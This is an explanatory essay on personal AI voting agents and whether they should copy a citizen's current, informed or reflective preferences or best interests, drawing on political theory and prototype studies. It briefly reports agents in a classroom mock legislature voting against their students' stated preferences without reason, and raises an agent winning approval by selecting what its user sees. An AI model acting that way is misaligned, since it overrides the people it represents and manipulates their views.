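# Should a personal voting agent copy a citizen's current preferences or their informed ones?

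## What is a personal voting agent, and what could it be told to copy?

A personal voting agent is software that casts or recommends votes for one citizen. It keeps a record of that person's opinions, reads a bill or ballot measure, and chooses yes or no. Most recent versions run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, because it can read both the person's opinions and the bill's text as ordinary prose. The agents in the research literature are prototypes, and their votes are not binding.

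The designer of a personal voting agent has to decide what it should copy. It could copy the vote the citizen would cast today. But people often vote on measures they know little about, and an agent has time to read everything, so it could instead aim for the vote they would cast if they knew more or had thought about it longer. It could also vote for whatever would be good for them, regardless of what they would choose. These instructions can produce different votes for the same person.

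### From a person to a vote

The agent first needs data about its citizen. César Hidalgo's *Augmented Democracy*, a set of questions and answers about the idea he named, distinguishes active data (questionnaires, and the corrections a user makes when the software predicts wrongly) from passive data such as reading habits, purchases and social media activity. Newer systems tend to interview the citizen. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks a person how to divide a budget, follows up with two questions about their opinions, and then ends the interview.

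The software then turns this material into a profile, which may be a few lines of demographic facts and past choices or closer to a page of notes. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026, *HABERMOLT*) built a public website, Habermolt, to study such agents. Each agent there keeps a free-text memory of its user, which the user can open and edit. When a proposal arrives, the model receives it together with the profile and returns a vote or the probability of a yes. Developers can prompt one general model for everybody, so that only the profile differs between citizens, or they can fine-tune the model by training it further on recorded choices to improve its predictions.

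Citizens could separately choose how closely to supervise the agent. In his TED talk *A bold idea to replace politicians* (2018), Hidalgo imagined that some users would leave it on autopilot, some would make it ask before every vote, and others would choose something in between.

### From augmented democracy to working prototypes

Hidalgo came up with the scheme he called augmented democracy in January 2018. Digital twins, which are software models of individual people, would let citizens take part directly in far more decisions than they have time for. Anthis and colleagues trace the idea of software proxies to work on "e-democracy" from 2005, but the technology of the time allowed little testing.

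His argument starts from citizens' limited attention. He pointed out in the talk that the 114th United States Congress considered more than 6,000 bills in the House and more than 3,000 in the Senate. No citizen could study them all, and better communication does not change that. Hidalgo also cites low participation in online direct democracy. Madrid, a city of millions, lets residents vote on how to spend tens of millions of euros, but only a few proposals ever attract more than a few dozen votes. Politicians reduce the work for voters by offering packages of positions, but a voter who is conservative on some issues and very progressive on others may find no package that fits. An agent that represents only that voter would not need to bundle positions. Hidalgo wanted libraries, graduate schools and nonprofits to try such agents first, in unofficial votes, because he thought the software available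 at the time was not good enough.

One of his answers fits poorly with the rest. Asked whether people are prepared to make complex political decisions, he replies, "For the most part, no." He adds that people learn by taking responsibility and trying. This is reasonable for people who vote themselves, but it is less clear who learns anything when a twin reproduces a vote that its owner never thought about.

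Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested the idea with language models in a 2024 paper, reprinted as the first chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). They used data from a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, where 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. They fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the participants and had them predict the choices of the other half from a short description of each person, including age, education and political orientation. The best model predicted about 77% of choices correctly and the next three about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

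A more informative test compares the models with a simple rule that assigns Lula's proposals to left-wing participants and Bolsonaro's to right-wing ones. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons, so they had picked up something beyond left and right. However, they predicted liberals and college graduates better than others, and in some cases chose the same option less than 70% of the time when the order of the two options was swapped. All six models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model could do. A model given only someone's demographics also imitates a type of person rather than that particular individual.

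*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines representation by outcomes. An agent represents a person if replacing the person with the agent in the group's procedure doesn't change how much the results are worth, on average, to the participants. The agent doesn't need to reproduce the person's exact words, since much of what people write has no effect on the decision. Jarrett and colleagues tested this on data from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom, who had criticised draft consensus statements on political questions in groups of three to five. When fine-tuned models wrote the criticisms instead, the revised statements scored about as well as those based on people's own criticisms, although another model did the scoring rather than the participants.

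This definition suits small groups better than elections. One vote in a national referendum almost never changes the result, so an agent that tossed a coin to cast one citizen's vote would meet the definition. A personal voting agent has to match its citizen on each vote, whether or not that vote changes the result. Jarrett's team trained their models for simulation rather than voting, and explicitly not as substitutes for human accountability.

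By 2026, agents on Habermolt were joining debates on a schedule, writing opinions on behalf of real users and ranking candidate statements, often without the user knowing about the debate. Low and colleagues found that opinions written from memory alone resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic (an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 is the maximum). In one debate, 36 of 54 memory-only opinions opened with the same phrase. The study had only 33 interview-based opinions, but the pattern is consistent with a model filling gaps in a user's profile with its own defaults.

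In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 746 people took part in three ways of setting a budget for AI safety. They gave 7.6 out of 10 to joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 to sending an agent, and 6.1 to giving their input to a single AI that then worked alone. These agents argue rather than vote, but they raise the same question about what an agent should copy.

### Ana and the rent cap

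Ana, a hypothetical voter, supports a ballot measure that would cap rents in her city because she expects it to lower rents overall. Her current preference is to vote yes, since that is how she would vote now, with the knowledge and values she has.

Suppose someone shows her good evidence that the cap would shrink the supply of rental housing and so defeat its purpose. (Real rent caps may or may not do this, but the one in this example does.) Ana still wants lower rents overall, so she would now vote no. This is her informed preference, the vote she would cast if she knew the relevant facts and kept the same basic values.

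Ana then spends a few weeks thinking about the cap and discussing it with other people. She comes to put more weight on current tenants, who might have to leave their homes without it. She still accepts the evidence about supply, but she supports the cap again. Her reflective preference is how she would vote after this time to think and discuss, when her values may have changed as well as her beliefs. Replacing Ana's actual preference with either of these improved versions is called idealization.

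Ana also plans to move soon. The cap protects people who stay where they are, but she will be looking for a flat. Someone who considered only what would make Ana's life go best would vote no for her. This is someone else's judgment about her best interests, and it doesn't depend on whether she would ever choose that vote.

So the informed Ana and the adviser who looks after her interests both choose no, and their ballots would look the same. The informed no is a prediction about Ana, which she could prove wrong by reading the evidence and voting yes. Nothing she does could prove the adviser's no wrong, because it is a judgment about what is good for her. Even if she said that she knows she is moving and wants to protect her neighbours regardless, the cap would still be bad for her.

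This difference is easy to lose when there are only two categories. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) borrows the distinction between a delegate, who votes as the people represented would vote, and a trustee, who votes by their own judgment of what is best, a role Edmund Burke famously defended. The paper associates the trustee with both the values people would hold if they were better informed and what is in their best interest. For Ana, her informed preference and her best interest happen to agree. If she were not moving but already had a flat she meant to keep, the cap might well be good for her, but her informed preference would still be to vote against it.

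### Why current preference is the default

Most systems aim at current preferences, at least in how they are evaluated. Fulay and colleagues observe that researchers typically check AI representatives against data such as survey answers, and so judge them as delegates. (Their own experiment is an exception, because it has models estimate how a policy would affect a voter's welfare over up to thirty years, which is a best-interests target.) Gudiño-Rosero also treats a person's expressed preferences as the standard for a personal twin. In Hidalgo's scheme, the user corrects the twin after a wrong prediction, and a prediction can only be wrong if the user would have answered differently.

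The reason is mostly practical. Ana's survey answer already exists, but finding out how she would vote after reading the housing evidence requires showing it to her and asking again. Finding out what she would think after weeks of discussion requires holding those discussions.

Anthis and colleagues tell their agents to attend to the reasons people give, and allow an agent to change the position it argues for if the discussion proves a reason wrong. Ana's agent could then move from yes, her current preference, towards no, her informed one. But in their runs with simulated people, they measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget came to the one its simulated person had wanted beforehand, so an agent that rightly changed its position could have scored lower for doing so.

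The real participants' preferred budgets also shifted, by an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent represented them and 15.4 after they joined the discussion themselves. Some of that may be because people often answer the same question differently the second time. But if any of the shift reflects a real change in preferences, it isn't obvious that an agent should match a person's first answer.

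Habermolt users can revise anything their agent has written for them, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site ever revised one. Low and colleagues note that the platform cannot distinguish revisions that mean "my agent got this wrong" from those that mean "I have changed my mind". In the first case the agent failed to copy the user's current preference, but in the second it may have copied her preference perfectly before she changed it, possibly because of what she read in the debate.

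### Voting as if the investor had done the reading

The clearest proposal to go further is *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025), which would give everyone who invests through a mutual fund an agent for company votes. At present, the fund's managers vote the shares with little idea of what each investor wants. Some funds now let investors pick a voting policy from a menu, but only 2% of those eligible did so in a pilot by the fund company Vanguard. Others have proposed assemblies of about 150 randomly chosen investors, who would deliberate and write guidelines for the managers. The paper presents a design and a research plan but reports no experiment.

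The arithmetic is simple. Each investor's weight is their share of the money in the fund. The agent estimates the probability that the investor would support a given proposal, and the fund adds up weight times probability:

support for proposal k = Σ vᵢ · P(yᵢₖ = 1 | xᵢ, pₖ)

Here vᵢ is investor i's weight, xᵢ is what the system knows of their preferences, pₖ is the proposal, and yᵢₖ = 1 means a yes. Suppose one investor owns three quarters of a fund and has a 40% chance of supporting a proposal, and another owns the remaining quarter and has an 80% chance. Support is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 50%. If the fund first rounds each investor's chance to a yes or no, support drops to 25%. The paper allows either method, so even a system that only copies preferences involves a choice that can change the result of a vote.

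Two of the paper's five criteria for a good system conflict. "Voting preference fidelity" is how accurately the system captures and carries out what shareholders want. "Preference quality" is whether it arrives at the preferences they would have after learning about the proposal and thinking it through for a reasonable time. At first, the agents would mirror investors. The paper suggests that as models improve, agents could predict how investors would vote if they had the time and resources to study each issue. It links this ambition to Eliezer Yudkowsky's notion of extrapolated volition, roughly the choices people would make if they were better informed and more rational.

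That is still a claim about what the investor would choose, so it does not depend on what is in their best interests. But the two criteria conflict when learning would change the vote. Fidelity requires a yes vote for Ana, while learning the facts would lead her to vote no. Quality also covers both learning and reasoning, which can favour different votes. The facts alone turn Ana against the cap, but further thought brings her back to supporting it, so a designer told to maximise preference quality would not yet know how to cast her vote.

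Fulay and colleagues recommend asking investors open-ended questions as well as multiple-choice ones, to capture the reasons behind their views. Any version of informed preference needs these reasons. Ana's yes alone doesn't show which fact would change her mind, but if her agent also records that she said yes because she expects lower rents overall, it can identify evidence about supply as relevant to her vote.

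The paper's weak point is how it would test better-informed preferences. The formula includes the investor's preferences and the proposal, but not what the investor has read. Accuracy would be checked by collecting investors' actual votes on existing proposals, which measures how faithfully the agent copies them but not the quality of the votes. The paper lists modeling and evaluating better-informed preferences "without imposing a singular 'correct' preference" as a key challenge, and suggests that the agent could show its reasoned conclusion to the investor for approval. That would be a real safeguard, but it would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, because the investor has to read the case for a different vote before she can sensibly agree to it.

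## What do the delegate and trustee models say, and do they fit software?

In his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774), Burke told voters that a representative owes them his judgment as well as his work. Writers on AI representatives often quote this sentence. Fulay and colleagues use it to explain what an AI trustee would do, and it also appears in Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*, an account of a Stanford class in which thirty students built personal voting agents. But Burke was arguing about members of Parliament, and some of his reasons depend on features of Parliament that software doesn't share.

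### Burke's argument against instructions

Bristol elected two members of Parliament, Henry Cruger and Burke. Cruger told the voters that their instructions should bind their members. Burke spoke next and refused to be bound. He agreed that a representative should stay in constant touch with his constituents, give great weight to their wishes and always put their interest before his own. But he said a representative also owes them his judgment, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion."

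Burke agreed that the voters' will ought to prevail if government were only a matter of will, but he argued that making law takes reason and judgment. People reason badly, he thought, when they fix the conclusion before the discussion starts. Binding instructions have this effect because voters, perhaps three hundred miles from Westminster, settle the vote before their representative hears the arguments there.

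Burke also argued that Bristol's member should seek the good of the whole nation. He saw Parliament as the deliberative assembly of one nation with one interest, rather than a congress of ambassadors from hostile interests who each have to push their own side's case. If Bristol had an interest or formed a hasty opinion that clearly conflicted with the good of everyone else, its member should be as unwilling as any other to act on it.

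Someone who accepts only the point about discussion could let a member depart from Bristol's opinion for Bristol's own good. Under the point about the nation, the member would also have to vote against Bristol's interests when they conflict with the nation's.

AI researchers have kept the word "trustee" but changed whom the trustee works for. The trustee in the experiment by Fulay and colleagues tries to maximise one voter's welfare. Burke, as the political theorist Hanna Pitkin showed in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), hardly thought of interests as belonging to individuals. He spoke of a few broad, mostly economic interests, such as farming and trade, which he treated as existing apart from any particular farmer or merchant. He thought Birmingham, which elected no members of Parliament, still had representation of a kind, because Bristol's members looked after the trading interest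 that both cities shared.

A Burkean agent would cast Ana's ballot according to whether the rent cap was good for the whole city, or the whole country, without considering her interest in finding a flat. Its vote might match neither what she wants nor what is best for her. Anyone who proposes an AI trustee for a single voter therefore needs a different argument from Burke's.

### Why voters might prefer a delegate

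Burke acted on his own judgement, as he had said he would, notably over trade with Ireland, and the voters of Bristol resented it. By 1780 he could see that he would lose, so he withdrew from the poll and accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. He stayed in the Commons until 1794, despite having lost the support of Bristol's voters.

Supporters of the delegate model argue first from consent. Voters send a member to do a job they could in principle do themselves, and if he does the opposite of what they asked, he can hardly claim that they acted through him. Instructions also make him easier to hold to account. If he promised to vote against a tax and then voted for it, anyone can see that he broke his promise, whereas a member who promised only his best judgment can defend almost any vote.

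The case for independence also assumes, as Burke did, that representatives judge better than the people who elect them. On Pitkin's reading, Burke thought the mass of the people incapable of governing themselves and wanted a "natural aristocracy" to discover what was good for the nation. Someone who doubts that such an aristocracy exists, or who expects it to mistake its own comfort for the national good, will prefer representatives who follow instructions. James Madison favoured government by elected representatives, but warned in a line that Fulay and colleagues quote that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm."

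The Paris Commune embraced binding mandates, but the Netherlands and most other Western democracies abolished them long ago, according to *Modes of Political Representation* (Andeweg and Thomassen, 2005). Many voters still want something close to them. In a Dutch survey from May 2002, 78% of voters said that politicians should above all translate citizens' views into policy as accurately as possible, rather than seek support for their own party's views. Only 33% of members of parliament had given that answer the year before. An agent that copied current preferences would do roughly what those voters wanted politicians to do.

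### Pitkin on independence and conflict

Pitkin thought each side was right about part of what representation means. She imagines going to a business conference on behalf of Jones, who is bad with figures. When the time comes to decide, she could ask what Jones would do, but he would be baffled by the accounts and probably choose wrongly. Nobody would expect his representative to do the same. So copying fails even when there is only one person to represent, and the alternatives she sees are to do what Jones would want or to do what is best for him.

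"What Jones would want" is ambiguous, though. He presumably wants a sound deal, and would pick one if he could follow the accounts. An agent that votes for Ana's informed preference interprets her wishes in the same way. But Jones sent someone else because he knew he couldn't read the accounts, whereas Ana may have set up an agent only because she is busy. If so, she hasn't conceded that her opinion on rents needs correcting.

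Pitkin rejects both extremes. A representative who only carries out orders isn't really acting, and constituents are no longer present in the actions of one who ignores them. Representatives should act independently and in their constituents' interest while remaining responsive to them. They must not persistently go against their constituents' wishes without a good reason, one that explains why those wishes differ from the constituents' interests. By this standard, an agent that copied current preferences perfectly would be more like a tool than a representative, though some citizens may want that.

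Her rule would be easier to enforce on software than on politicians, because an agent can log every vote alongside what its citizen said she wanted. An agent that departed from Ana's view on two votes in fifty, and showed her the fact she was missing each time, would pass. Thirty departures would require extensive justification.

Deciding what counts as a good reason is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* objects that Pitkin never adequately specifies how to identify people's objective interests. Her rule therefore can't settle a disagreement between Ana and a best-interests agent about what is good for Ana. An agent that aims at Ana's informed preference can rely on a narrower kind of reason. It needs a fact about housing supply, which she can check, but not a theory of her welfare.

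### More than two roles

Dutch members of parliament have increasingly declined to choose between the two models. Andeweg and Thomassen report that in 1972, 71% thought a member should follow his or her own judgment over the views of the party's voters. By 2001, only 40% thought so, 21% would follow the voters, and about 40% said it depends.

*Rethinking Representation* (Mansbridge, 2003) distinguishes four kinds of representation that researchers had observed among American legislators. In the traditional "promissory" kind, politicians make promises during a campaign and then keep or break them. "Anticipatory" representatives try to predict what voters will approve of at the next election. "Gyroscopic" representatives rely on their own principles and common sense, so voters have to choose people whose principles they like. "Surrogate" representatives speak for people outside their districts.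 Mansbridge argues that none of the three newer kinds meets the standard of accountability used for promissory representation, and that each needs its own standards.

Most of these kinds have a counterpart in software. An agent that sticks to the answers from its set-up interview is promissory. An investor who picks a ready-made voting policy because it already leans toward her views, and then doesn't change it, has something like a gyroscopic representative. An anticipatory agent would try to vote in ways that Ana will approve of when she looks back. If she has learned about housing supply by then, this brings the agent close to her informed preference. But if she gets most of her news about the cap from the same agent, it could also win her approval by choosing what to show her.

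Rehfeld's *Representation Rethought* (2009) argued that the usual debate over delegates and trustees treats three questions as one: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgment the representative relies on, and how far the representative responds to sanctions such as losing office. Each question has two answers, which gives eight types of representative, including odd-sounding ones such as instructed trustees and independent delegates. Rehfeld also claimed that these questions apply to any decision maker, elected or not, which makes them easier to apply to software than Burke's speech.

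For Ana's agent, the answers would look like this:

| Target | Whose good? | Whose judgment? | If Ana objects to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preference | Whatever good Ana has in mind | Ana's, on both facts and values | The agent should change it |
| Informed preference | Whatever good Ana has in mind | Ana's on values, the agent's on facts | The agent should change it if she has seen the evidence |
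| Reflective preference | Whatever good Ana would have in mind after reflection | The judgment Ana would reach later, as the agent predicts it | Her objection counts for less until she has done the thinking |
| Best interests | Ana's own | The agent's, or its designer's | The agent can hold firm unless she reveals something about her welfare |

The last column gives what each target implies, but a designer doesn't have to follow it. The agents in the Free Systems class were supposed to represent the students' own preferences, yet during a mock legislature the students could not edit, redirect or veto what their agents did. A company could also sell a best-interests agent that its user can overrule at any time. Responsiveness depends on how someone builds and runs the agent.

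An agent that predicts informed preferences is neither a delegate nor a trustee. A delegate would vote yes on the rent cap, as Ana would today, but this agent votes no. A trustee would follow their own judgment of what is best, which this agent isn't allowed to do. Suppose the underlying model's default stance, its answer when no voter is mentioned, is that high rents are good for a city. The agent would still have to cast the vote that an informed Ana would choose in order to lower them. It uses its own judgment about housing supply and about how Ana would respond to the evidence, but it takes the goal of the vote from her values.

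Researchers have used both labels for agents that follow a citizen's informed preferences. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay and colleagues group this approach with the trustee's role. In the paper on shareholders, Fulay and colleagues call AI proxies delegates, even the better-informed ones they hope for, and reserve "trustees" for investor assemblies. A programmer couldn't work out from either label what to do when Ana's opinion rests on a mistake.

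### Burke's premises, applied to an agent

Ana's agent casts a citizen's vote, whereas a member of Parliament votes as a legislator after the citizens have voted. Burke did not suggest at Bristol that electors should let someone else's judgment decide their own ballots, and earlier in the same speech he defended their right to vote at some length. A losing candidate wanted to strike out more than two thousand votes, arguing that the men who cast them had no right to vote. Burke called this a "massacre" of suffrages, and he didn't ask how well those men had understood the issues.

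Citizens who vote on a ballot measure are making law themselves, so Burke's point that lawmaking takes reason applies to them as well. Whether a rent cap lowers rents is a question of fact, which Ana's wishes can't settle. But what she wants from housing policy is largely a matter of will, and Burke conceded that voters should be superior on such matters. Together, these claims give some support to an agent that corrects Ana's factual errors and leaves her values alone, but much less to one that votes for her best interests.

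The argument from discussion mostly fails for Ana's agent, because it sits in no assembly and hears no debate that she is missing. It reads the measure and perhaps the campaign material, which she could read too, and it can message her before the vote. The argument keeps some force if she gave her instructions before anyone drafted the measure, since in a January interview she couldn't consider a clause that first appears in October. But the agent can ask her again, whereas Burke could not consult his constituents before every vote in the Commons.

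Some designs do put agents in an assembly. In the mock legislature run by Free Systems, each student's agent received a hundred tokens and could make public statements, or trade tokens for votes, on three divisive shareholder proposals. The agents traded heavily, and much of the trading was pointless because they paid others that were already going to vote their way. One agent voted against every one of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. Another flipped on the proposal its student cared about most. This was a single classroom run with agents built on a small, older model, so it is weak evidence about what better agents would do. Still, Burke let members depart from instructions because they would hear arguments, which doesn't justify departing from them in exchange for tokens.

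Burke's premise of a single national interest fits worst. He had to weigh Bristol's interests against those of the rest of an empire, but Ana's agent represents only her, and other people's ballots represent their interests. It could even be dangerous for agents to vote for the general good. Burke's Parliament had several hundred members who could disagree about what that was. If a hundred thousand agents ran on the same model and each voted for what it rated as the general good, all their votes would reflect one opinion.

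Burke also relied on conscience. He described his judgment as a trust from Providence, and he expected to answer for any abuse of it. Free Systems observes that real legislators also have constituents, careers and money at stake, while the tokens in the classroom were not connected to anything real. The company behind an agent does have something at stake, and Burke's demand that a representative put the constituents' interest before his own applies well to it. A company that lobbied against rent caps would have an obvious conflict of interest if it ran Ana's agent.

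### What could replace re-election

Bristol's voters waited six years for a chance to remove Burke. Ana could dismiss her agent in a minute, or veto a single vote and keep the agent. In that respect she has a stronger check than any voter has over a politician. But she has less evidence to judge her agent by. Voters can look at what happened to trade or prices under a government. One ballot among many thousands has no visible results of its own, so Ana can only examine the vote and the reasons for it.

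She could also test the agent before relying on it. Andeweg and Thomassen distinguish controls that come before a representative acts, such as screening candidates, from those that come afterwards, such as monitoring. Screening takes little effort with software. The Free Systems students voted on ten real shareholder proposals before they trained their agents, without knowing that their votes would later serve as a test. On average, the agents matched 62% of those votes, where guessing would match about half. Two agents matched all ten. Most of the students therefore learned that their agents weren't ready from a test that had no consequences.

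However, the test had the same gap as the one proposed for shareholders. The class wanted agents to vote as the students would after reading each proposal carefully, but it scored the agents against the students' survey answers.

Explanations could partly replace elections as a way to hold a representative accountable. In later writing summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mansbridge argues that sanctions often don't work, and that it can be better to choose a representative who already shares your aims and then expect them to explain what they do. The representative can simply give reasons, as a court does in a written opinion, or both sides can ask questions and check whether they still agree. An agent could have that two-way discussion about every vote, which no politician has time to do. Ana could ask why it voted no and learn about housing supply. But a language model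 can write plausible reasons for either side of most questions, so its explanation won't necessarily reveal how it arrived at the vote.

The company would also face other checks. The same encyclopedia entry describes seven that Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane identified for international organisations, which mostly answer to no voters, and several could apply here. Courts could penalise a company that broke its duty to users, a public authority could supervise it, and rival developers could evaluate one another's agents. Customers could also leave, but that would give the company a reason to copy current preferences. Ana may well be happier with an agent that agrees with her than with one that votes against her stated view, even when the second has correctly predicted her informed preference.

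All the checks that depend on Ana work only if she has a view to compare with the agent's vote. Andeweg and Thomassen call the assumptions behind delegation demanding: voters must have stable preferences formed before politicians got involved, and the political agenda must be predictable. An agent that reads each new measure can cope with an unpredictable agenda, but it can't copy a preference the voter doesn't have. In the Free Systems class, people were often unsure what they thought. Sometimes Claude, the language model that interviewed them, put into words a principle they recognised as their own. At other times it felt more as if they were letting Claude do the thinking for them.

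## Do citizens have current preferences for an agent to copy?

Copying current preferences has the practical advantage that Ana can check the agent's ballot against her own. The check works only if her own ballot is a good record of what she wants. That is plausible for the rent cap, since she pays rent and has an opinion about it, but less plausible for a measure on refinancing the city's water bonds, which she first hears of in the voting booth. She will still tick a box, but if she would have ticked the other one a week later, an agent that matches her tick may not have copied a preference.

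### Answers that change

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an essay on a survey in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side both times. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, about ten would have. People's first-round answers also predicted their answers in a third round as accurately as their second-round answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second-round answers should have predicted better because they were more recent.

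Converse concluded that some people had firm views and many others were answering more or less at random. His account fitted best on the question of whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. He thought less than a fifth of the electorate had a real opinion on that. He called such unstable views "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay, according to the biographical article *Philip Converse*.

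John Zaller and Stanley Feldman thought that most of these people did have something in mind. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), they define a "consideration" as a reason for favouring one side of an issue. They assume that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues, and answer a question by averaging the ones that come to mind at the time. They also assume that chance partly determines which ones come to mind, but that people are more likely to think of those they have thought about recently.

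One teacher in their data emphatically wanted more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Both answers seem sincere. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, a look back at the 1992 book in which he developed the theory, Zaller (2012) describes a man who wants public services but hates paying for them. Around the April tax deadline he tells a pollster to cut services. A few months later, after a news report on teacher layoffs, he may say the opposite.

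To test the first assumption, interviewers in 1987 asked people what had gone through their minds as they answered survey questions. Depending on the issue, between 36% and 48% gave some sign of being torn. The share was about 75% when interviewers had people stop and think before answering. Staff produced these figures by sorting rambling remarks into categories, and they disagreed about 10% to 15% of cases, but even the lower figures are large enough to matter.

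This matters for any agent that interviews its citizen, because the interview affects what comes to mind. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but 73% were willing when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. Similarly, an agent might record Ana as a supporter of a housing measure if it first asked her about evictions, and as an opponent if it first asked about construction, even though it would have recorded her answers accurately in either case.

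### Is the survey to blame?

Other researchers attribute unstable survey answers to vague questions. Zaller compares such questions to a bathroom scale that is off by twenty or thirty pounds at random, which would make aוב constant weight appear to change. A vague question could do the same to a constant opinion, but averaging the answers to many questions reduces the error. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged many questions on the same broad area, such as government's role in the economy, and found well-structured, stable preferences. With enough questions, these preferences could be almost as stable as party loyalty, which changes very little.

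Averaging removes noise from any source, so the result doesn't show that the questions were at fault. In *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) separated people by whether they knew which candidate stood on which side of an issue. They used four economic questions that interviewers had asked the same Americans in 1972 and 1976, and averaged each person's answers within each year. The correlation between the two years was 0.88 for people who placed the candidates correctly on all four questions, but only 0.36 for those who got none right, even after averaging. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 40% of US citizens hold stable views on many policy issues.

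The same research also found that people who knew the parties' positions had stable views mainly when they agreed with their own party. If that holds for ballot measures, an agent that copies current preferences will work best for citizens whose votes could already be predicted from a party label, and poorly for everyone else, who seem to need it more.

Even if Ansolabehere's side is right, a stable average over many economic questions shows only a citizen's general outlook, while a ballot measure is a single question, usually a badly worded one. An agent may have a good estimate of Ana's views on government and markets and still be unable to predict her vote on water bonds.

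The newest evidence suggests that some of the instability is permanent. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same two-way question twice in one survey, with other questions in between. Most questions offered a choice between two invented candidates. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents gave a different answer the second time, minutes after the first. Neither improving the wording of questions nor putting the same prompt before both versions made a clear difference. The prompt result counts somewhat against Zaller's account, at least over such short gaps.

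Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in people themselves. In one of their experiments, they told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them, and asked them to vote in four races. The best strategy is to choose A every time, but 45% of people didn't. More attention helps only up to a point. People who spent two seconds on a question answered almost at random, but beyond about ten seconds instability stayed at 22%.

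These figures put a ceiling on how well any agent can copy. Suppose that 23% of people change their answer when nothing relevant has changed. If everyone is equally changeable, and each person picks their favoured option with probability p every time, then

2p(1 − p) = 0.23

which makes p about 0.87. An agent that always chose the favoured option would match a given answer 87% of the time. If instead 46% of people toss coins and the rest never waver, which is closer to Converse's picture, the best possible agent would match only 77%. Scores for personal twins so far run from 62% in the Stanford class to about 77% for the best model in Gudiño-Rosero's thesis. They come from different questions, so the comparison is loose, but a score of 77% could be mediocre or nearly perfect depending on how often the citizens agree with themselves. Developers could find out by asking each person twice.

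An agent that always picks Ana's likelier answer is also more consistent than Ana. When Jenke and King had Claude simulate 1,500 respondents, the simulated people changed their answers far less often than real ones. Most citizens would probably welcome this consistency, but it means the agent already improves slightly on the person it copies.

### Thirty students train their agents

The Stanford class is a practical example of copying preferences. Andy Hall ran it with Piper Fleming, who built the software, and Madeleine Mayhew. Each student talked to Claude about how they would vote and why, and the software stored the answers in a file. Before each vote, it pasted that file word for word into the instructions of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by Anthropic. Nobody fine-tuned the model, so the students' agents differed only in their files.

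The agents matched only 62% of their students' earlier votes on average, but two agents matched all ten. Those two agents' students had trained them quite differently.

One began with a paragraph on the issues she cared about most, including labour, gender and inequality, and then answered Claude's questions. After about twenty, she noticed that Claude kept asking about subjects her paragraph already covered. She asked for ten rapid-fire questions that would be hard for her, given everything she had said so far. Claude moved on to gun control and health care, which she hadn't yet given her views on.

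The other student answered only a few questions about proposals. He then told Claude to interview him about his values and push back on his answers to see whether he could defend them. Claude occasionally summarised what it had learned, and he corrected the summary. Free Systems concludes that concentrating on hard questions and arguing about the answers is probably a good way to train such agents, but notes that the approach needs repeated tests.

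Free Systems puts the odds of getting two perfect scores by coin toss at roughly 1 in 4,600, but the average agent did better than a coin toss. If thirty agents each had an independent 62% chance of being right on every proposal, two or more perfect scores would occur in about one class in forty. That is still unlikely, but some students are also easier to predict than others. Someone who supports every environmental and social proposal would get a good agent from almost any interview.

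Other students tried different methods, but Free Systems doesn't give their scores. One answered only five questions, but at length, giving a rule for each area, the evidence the agent should consult, and the exceptions. Another had Claude write a "constitution" for her based on the newsletters she follows. That is an odd source for her preferences, since people also read writers they disagree with.

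A fourth student let Claude choose all the questions. After ten questions, he asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on subjects he hadn't covered. Claude suggested that he didn't want to restrict anything, only to make things transparent. He had never said so, but he thought it was exactly right.

The class's organisers worried that Claude was sometimes doing the students' thinking for them, and in a case like this it would be hard to tell whether Claude discovered the principle or supplied it. On Zaller's account, a principle that someone has just read is bound to be near the top of his mind, so his agreement is weak evidence that he already held it. His earlier votes are better evidence. If the transparency principle predicts votes he cast a week before he read it, he probably held something like it already. Earlier votes also offer some reassurance about the student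 who argued with Claude. His agent matched ten votes he had cast before the argument, so the argument can't have pulled it far from the views he started with.

### Inferring a vote without correcting the voter

When a measure is new to the citizen, an agent can abstain, ask her, or infer a vote from her broader values. Abstaining is sometimes the most faithful option, because she may have no preference to copy. When a survey on George W. Bush's tax cuts let people say they hadn't thought about the issue, 53% of the less informed and 24% of the highly informed gave no opinion, according to Zaller. But if agents abstained whenever their citizens had no view, the least informed would go without a vote most often. Asking her takes up the time she hoped to save. So agents will often infer a vote, which is the one she would choose if she considered the measure. This idealizes her preferences slightly,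 but a copying agent can't avoid doing so if it is to vote at all.

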